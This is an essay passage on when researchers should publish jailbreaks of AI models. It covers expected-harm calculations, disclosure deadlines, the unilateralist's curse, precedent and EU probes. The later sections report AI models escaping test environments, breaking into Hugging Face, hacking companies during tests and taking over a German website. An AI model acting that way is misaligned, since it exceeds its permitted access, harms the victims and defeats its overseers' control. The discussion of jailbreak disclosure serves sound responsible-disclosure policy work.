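An employee who tells the attorney general that managers are ignoring a jailbreak is a whistleblower on any of these accounts. If the authorities do nothing, the employee has a good moral case for telling the press, even though American law may not protect that disclosure. A contracted tester has a similar case for revealing that a serious jailbreak exists and that the company hasn't fixed it, although the NDA makes this legally risky. Ruth doesn't need to call herself a whistleblower or a dissident to publish the same facts, because she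 owes the company very little.

The defence is much weaker if somebody publishes a flaw to win an argument about something else. Suppose an activist who thinks Anthropic shouldn't build more powerful AI posts a working jailbreak of its model to embarrass it. The jailbreak shows that one safeguard failed, which is relevant to whether the company is careful, but it doesn't show that the company should stop its research. The people an attack might harm may not agree with the activist. Rawls would object to the threat, and Delmas's more permissive view doesn't allow the activist to use strangers' safety as leverage.

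## How should accountability be weighed against help to attackers and the precedent set?

Publishing a flaw reduces total harm only if it shortens the time to a fix by a larger factor than it increases the rate of attacks. Publishing a working jailbreak may sometimes meet that condition, but a redacted announcement will usually do better. Accountability and precedent are good reasons to announce a flaw that a company has neglected, but much weaker reasons to publish the means of exploiting it.

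### How much harm does one flaw cause?

The expected harm from a flaw is the number of attacks per day, times the number of days until the developer fixes it, times the average harm per attack. This is an average over possible outcomes, so an expected 1.2 attacks could turn out to be none or several.

The researcher Ruth has a jailbreak that helps people break into home security cameras. While hardly anyone knows about it, it might lead to 0.01 attacks a day. If the company would take 120 days to fix it, the expected number of attacks is 120 × 0.01 = 1.2. If Ruth publishes the full text, the company might fix it in 10 days, but the rate might rise to 0.1 attacks a day, giving an expected 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 attacks. Publication leads to slightly fewer expected attacks because the fix arrives 12 times sooner, while attacks are only 10 times as frequent.

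This is a thin margin when the risk falls on other people. If the fix took 13 days instead of 10, the expected number would be 1.3 and publication would do more harm than silence. Ruth can't know the numbers that precisely, and the studies of patching and attacks don't help much, because they covered ordinary software and never measured both effects for the same flaws.

Ruth could also announce the flaw without the jailbreak, so publishing the full text should be compared with that option rather than with silence. If the redacted announcement got the flaw fixed in 60 days and raised the rate only to 0.012 attacks a day, the expected number of attacks would be 0.72. The fix would take six times as long as it would after publishing the full text, but the redacted announcement would still be safer. It would be the worse choice only if the fix took more than 83 days.

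The quality of the fix also matters. When testers published failures in xAI's and Microsoft's systems, the companies quickly filtered some requests, but others still worked. If the company in Ruth's case responded the same way on day 10, attackers might find a variation of her jailbreak that still worked. Even if attacks then fell back to 0.01 a day, the 110 days until a proper fix would add 1.1 attacks, for a total of 2.1, nearly twice as many as if she had said nothing.

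### What if nobody can fix it?

Public pressure cannot shorten the danger from an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If they use their copies for 1,000 days and publishing a jailbreak raises the rate of attacks from 0.01 to 0.1 a day, the total rises from 10 attacks to 100. The real increase may be much smaller, because skilled attackers can remove the safeguards without help. But any increase is a net harm unless publication also leads to safer future models that prevent more attacks than it caused.

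Deadlines also make little sense for a problem that nobody can solve in time. Imagine that a biologist discovered an easy way to make a dangerous virus and gave a health agency 90 days to respond. The agency might agree that the danger was serious but explain that it had been working on pandemic defences for decades and would not finish this year. Publishing the method on day 91 would endanger everyone over a deadline the agency could not have met.

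### What about a small chance of mass casualties?

A higher death toll per attack does not by itself change which option is better, because it multiplies the expected deaths from both options by the same factor. If every attack in Ruth's first example killed 1,000 people, the expected toll would be 1,200 deaths without publication and 1,000 with it, so publication would still be better.

Weapons advice differs because people keep it after the developer has fixed the model, so the number of people who obtain it matters more than the number of days the jailbreak works. Perhaps two people would obtain it during 120 quiet days, and 500 would obtain it in the 10 days after publication. If each of them has a one in a million chance of using it to kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths rises from 0.02 to 5. If the chance is one in 100,000, it rises from 0.2 to 50. Nobody has the data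 to say which chance is closer to the truth.

In the first of these cases, there is about a 99.95% chance that nobody dies after publication, so a good outcome is very weak evidence that publishing this kind of jailbreak was safe. The finder might still conclude that the critics had exaggerated.

### How long should a deadline be?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to keep a flaw secret, and how the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor saves money by working more slowly, but its customers lose more the longer it takes, because some attackers find the flaw on their own. The vendor bears only part of those losses, for instance through lost sales, so it usually patches later than would be best overall.

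A deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because if a public body publishes the flaw before there is a patch, customers' losses jump and the vendor bears part of the increase.

Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a patch costs the vendor $900,000 divided by the number of days spent on it, so a 30-day patch costs $30,000 and a 90-day patch costs $10,000. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day while it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses and chooses the patch date that costs it least.

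| Policy | Vendor patches on | Cost of patch | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | Day 95 | $9,500 | $94,900 | $104,400 |
| 30-day deadline | Day 30 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Instant publication | Day 30 | $30,000 | $300,000 | $330,000 |

Publishing a flaw immediately gets it patched no sooner than setting a deadline for publication, and it exposes customers to a higher rate of attack while the vendor writes the patch. Keeping the flaw secret permanently avoids that higher rate, but lets the vendor take three times as long to patch it. The deadline works best because the vendor patches just in time and nobody has to carry out the threat to publish.

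Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving vendors longer does not always produce a better patch, which matters when a vendor asks for more time to improve one. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the best deadline is shorter.

Publishing a dangerous flaw is a poor way to pressure the companies that most need it, because a short deadline can backfire when a vendor cares very little about its customers. In the same example, a vendor that bore only 1% of its customers' losses would wait until day 300 to fix the flaw under permanent secrecy, and until day 95 if the flaw were published. A 30-day deadline would leave customers facing the higher rate of attack for 65 days, and the total cost would be about $688,000, compared with $303,000 under secrecy.

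Embarrassing the company may work better. If a redacted announcement made the same vendor bear 10% of the losses instead of 1%, and added no attacks, the vendor would patch on day 95 instead of day 300. Customers would lose about $95,000 instead of $300,000. Bad publicity may not affect a real company this much, but pressing a company with evidence rather than the risk of attacks has the advantage of making neglect more expensive for the company without making it more expensive for customers.

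The right deadline also depends on how often attackers would find the flaw themselves. Rediscovery makes waiting riskier, which is why several organisations shortened their deadlines in 2026 after AI tools began finding the same flaws for many people. A finder rarely knows the figures that Arora, Telang and Xu assume their public body knows, but can ask the developer how long a fix will take and check whether the answer is believable.

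### What does accountability add?

Exposing one neglected flaw may also lead the company to handle later ones better, which the calculation so far leaves out. Suppose the company in Ruth's case will face 50 more jailbreaks like hers, each causing 1.2 attacks, 60 in all. If public criticism led it to cut the time it takes to fix them by a quarter, that would prevent 15 attacks. Even a one in ten chance of such a change would prevent 1.5 attacks on average, much more than the 0.2 prevented by full publication of the original flaw.

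Ruth can therefore reasonably care more about the company's future behaviour than about this one jailbreak. But this argument is easy to abuse, because she could justify almost anything by assuming enough future flaws and a large enough chance of reform. Companies have so far mostly responded to publicity by blocking particular requests, so a one in ten chance of reform may be too optimistic. She also has to show that the full text would produce more reform than the redacted version.

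Some benefits of accountability do depend on somebody having the working jailbreak. Engineers usually need it to improve safeguards, including those at other companies whose models have the same weakness. But Ruth can send it to them privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to share jailbreaks and fixes routinely, much as companies share crash data from self-driving cars. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has already arranged an agreement that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

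Independent testers also need working jailbreaks to measure how often a model fails, but everyone else needs only the results. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would publish repair times, how often people find jailbreaks in each model, and how severe those jailbreaks are. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals when a company grades a jailbreak too leniently. The company's leaders could overrule the expert only by signing off on the decision to do so, and published statistics would show how often this happened.

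The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, already runs a cruder kind of public scoring, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies on safety. In its summer 2026 index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. Grades like these put some pressure on companies without helping attackers. But they depend heavily on the panel's judgement, so companies can dispute them more easily than a measured failure rate.

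To write new rules, legislators need to know that safeguards fail, what could happen as a result and whether companies respond. They don't need attack instructions to be made public. US officials acted against Claude Fable 5 based on an unpublished report, though they did so far too hastily.

The main exception is when a company denies the flaw and no expert the public would trust is willing to examine it. Publishing the jailbreak would then let anyone check, but even this can often wait until the company has fixed the flaw, since the delay doesn't remove the benefits for how future flaws are handled. Before publishing the method, Ruth should also make sure it no longer works on other companies' models, which is harder for jailbreaks than for most software bugs.

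### Why careful people can still publish too often

Ruth might weigh all this honestly and still get it wrong. If ten people have found the same jailbreak, it takes only one of them to make it public, and that person is likely to be whoever most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder is often the person who most overestimated the item's value.

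In one model, everyone wants to do what is best overall, but each person estimates an action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one person acts wrongly, the chance that at least one of *N* independent people does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that publishing a jailbreak would do somewhat more harm than good, with a true value of −1, and that people's errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A person publishes if they overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 31% of the time. Even if nobody is reckless or biased, the chance that at least one person publishes is 52% with two independent judges, 84% with five, and 97.5% with ten.

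One remedy that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is for people to share their evidence before deciding, though this is awkward when the evidence is dangerous. Ruth can partly avoid this problem by telling a few people who have handled similar flaws what the jailbreak does, without giving them its text.

She could also demand a larger expected benefit before publishing. In the example with ten people, if each published only when their estimate was above about 2.6, instead of above zero, the combined chance of a mistake would fall back to 31%. If publishing were worthwhile, with a true value of +1, there would still be a 91% chance that at least one of the ten published.

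Another remedy is to accept a group's decision without necessarily agreeing with it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because one person's error is usually smaller than the largest error among ten people. Their practical suggestions are to follow existing rules, hold a vote, or, if the people involved can't communicate, imagine how a vote would go. They leave open whether the vote should include everyone the decision affects. If it did, camera owners would probably vote to warn people about Ruth's jailbreak but not to publish its text.

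The unilateralist's curse is a much weaker objection to a redacted announcement. If the announcement would do more good than harm, having ten people who could make it increases the chance that somebody does.

### Would a rule against acting alone protect bad companies?

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that some people who ignored the majority seem, in hindsight, to have been right. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to it presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. A vote that included the public might also have supported Ellsberg. And in societies that strongly discouraged independent action, the unilateralist's curse may have brought the amount of such action closer to the right level.

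The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that institutions still discourage dissenters by suing them or denying them money and promotion, so a general rule of conformity would add to a pressure that is already too strong. Some AI testers do face this kind of pressure, since they may have signed permanent NDAs or depend on companies for access. Instead of a general rule, the essay recommends arguing about specific harms. It also accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution, so it gives little support to publishing the most dangerous jailbreaks.

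One reader of the essay replied that a majority opinion carries less weight if everyone who holds it got it from the same person. Ten testers who all trust the developer's claim that a jailbreak is minor have made only one independent judgement between them. Another reader noted that many of the officials who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers were involved in what the papers revealed, so they were not neutral judges of the public good. If Ruth wants advice on whether to publish, she should ask at least some people with no stake in the company.

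*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect everyone equally, because people who know they may be wrong will act more cautiously. That is true, and Bostrom and colleagues say much the same about ideally rational people. But the people most likely to rush to publish are the least likely to be cautious in this way.

The unilateralist's curse applies to companies too. If ten developers could release a risky model, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to release it first. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that large technology companies should take the curse into account because they can release products to huge numbers of people before regulators catch up. A company that objects to Ruth deciding alone also acted alone when it released the chatbot and left its safeguards unrepaired.

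A company can also wrongly keep information secret. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cases where any one party can block an action, such as vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If announcing a flaw had a true value of +1 and each of ten companies could veto the announcement, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so would again be 97.5%. A researcher whose jailbreak works on several models could face this problem if every developer's NDA required its consent to publish.

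For both reasons, it would be better if neither the finder nor the company had the final say. Armstrong observes that institutions often make individual mistakes harmless. A chemist can safely recommend a promising drug that may have side effects, because years of testing will follow. No later check follows the publication of a jailbreak. He thinks people acting alone need to be most careful about rare disasters, weakly regulated activities and new technologies, and he expected future AI to combine all three.

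### What do other companies and finders learn?

Developers and finders deal with each other repeatedly, so what happens to one report affects how people handle the next. For example, if a repair costs a company $50,000 and being exposed for neglecting it would cost $1 million, the repair is cheaper whenever the chance of exposure is above 5%. Ruth can't change that chance much by herself, but it could rise a great deal if finders routinely exposed companies that ignore reports.

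Publishing flaws pushes companies to act only if they can avoid the worst of the publicity by cooperating. A company has less reason to answer finders' emails if they will publish working jailbreaks whatever it does, but it can ignore their reports without consequence if they never publish anything. The most useful precedent is a predictable one, in which finders report the flaw privately, wait for a stated time, publicize any neglect without explaining how to exploit the flaw, and credit companies that fix it.

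A pattern of reckless publication could lead developers to close accounts and restrict testing to people they already trust. It may also invite legal threats like the one many researchers saw in Microsoft's statement about Nightmare Eclipse, and those threats frighten careful researchers too. So far the evidence about access is mixed. Anthropic opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks under outside pressure, but the pressure came from the government, not from a published jailbreak.

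Competitors could also adopt the tactic. A developer could pay a team to search for jailbreaks in a rival's model and announce one on the day of a product launch. The announcement might be true and useful, but customers would hear only about the rival's failures. Any developer that does this should disclose that it paid for the work and publish the results of the same tests on its own models.

Officials may also stop paying attention if there are too many alarms. If they investigate 50 frightening announcements in a year and 48 turn out to be trivial, they may not examine the next one carefully. There is no sign of this yet in Brussels. When the European Commission received a report about OpenAI's agents taking over a German website, a spokesman said there had been "many losses of control recently" and that the Commission took them extremely seriously, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI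 Agents' Takeover of German Site*. A standard measure of severity would help officials stay alert by letting them set aside trivial cases quickly.

### Do companies suffer for admitting failures?

The Commission's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic is an early test of this. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub. The next day, it revealed that others had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Both developers had told the Commission about their incidents before telling the public, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

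In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The requests partly concerned whether the companies test models in environments the models can't break out of.

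Formal EU proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission said only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of yearly sales.

Other developers could conclude that they should keep quiet about such incidents, but there are reasons to doubt that the Commission is punishing honesty. MLex reported that the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, so companies that had admitted nothing also faced questions. The Commission has not fined anyone. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the hacked companies might have spoken up anyway.

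OpenAI's openness also earned it some goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help in investigating and repairing the damage.

The legal outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, although legal experts have questioned whether the law covers this. If the exemption applies, companies may conclude that a dangerous test has few legal consequences in Europe. Otherwise, they will watch closely how the Commission treats a company that came forward.

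The size of the fines could strongly affect whether companies report incidents. If a concealed incident has a 20% chance of coming out, and the fine is €100 million whether or not the company reported it, hiding the incident costs €20 million on average and reporting it costs €100 million. Reporting becomes cheaper only if the fine for concealment is more than five times the fine for a reported incident. If fines are limited to 3% of sales, the Commission would have to fine a company that reported promptly less than 0.6%. The Commission can investigate a company that came forward without discouraging others from doing so, as long as it makes concealment much more expensive.

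The same problem affects private reports of jailbreaks, which a company may ignore for fear of being sued. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that liability worries developers, noting that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after public criticism.

Lawmakers could encourage companies to respond to reported flaws by giving them limited legal protection. American evidence rules already generally stop people from using a later repair to prove that a company was negligent. A similar rule could cover acknowledging and repairing a reported jailbreak, while still letting victims show that a company had ignored the report.

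### What if nobody publishes?

Finders who keep quiet to avoid encouraging reckless people also set a precedent, and it may encourage companies to be careless. If a developer ignores a serious report and nobody finds out, its competitors have less reason to pay people to answer the reports they receive. Companies that run reporting channels may even look worse than companies that don't, because they receive more reports and have more failures to admit.

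This is a good reason for Ruth to make the company's neglect public. Comparing companies would be even more useful. The researchers who found Whisper Leak, a flaw that could reveal the subject of encrypted chatbot conversations, reported which companies had fixed it and roughly when, so the companies that acted got some credit.

Naming the companies that did nothing is riskier if attackers already know how to exploit the flaw, because they learn which products are still vulnerable. If the text of a jailbreak remains secret, naming the companies helps attackers much less, and customers need the names to choose a safer product.
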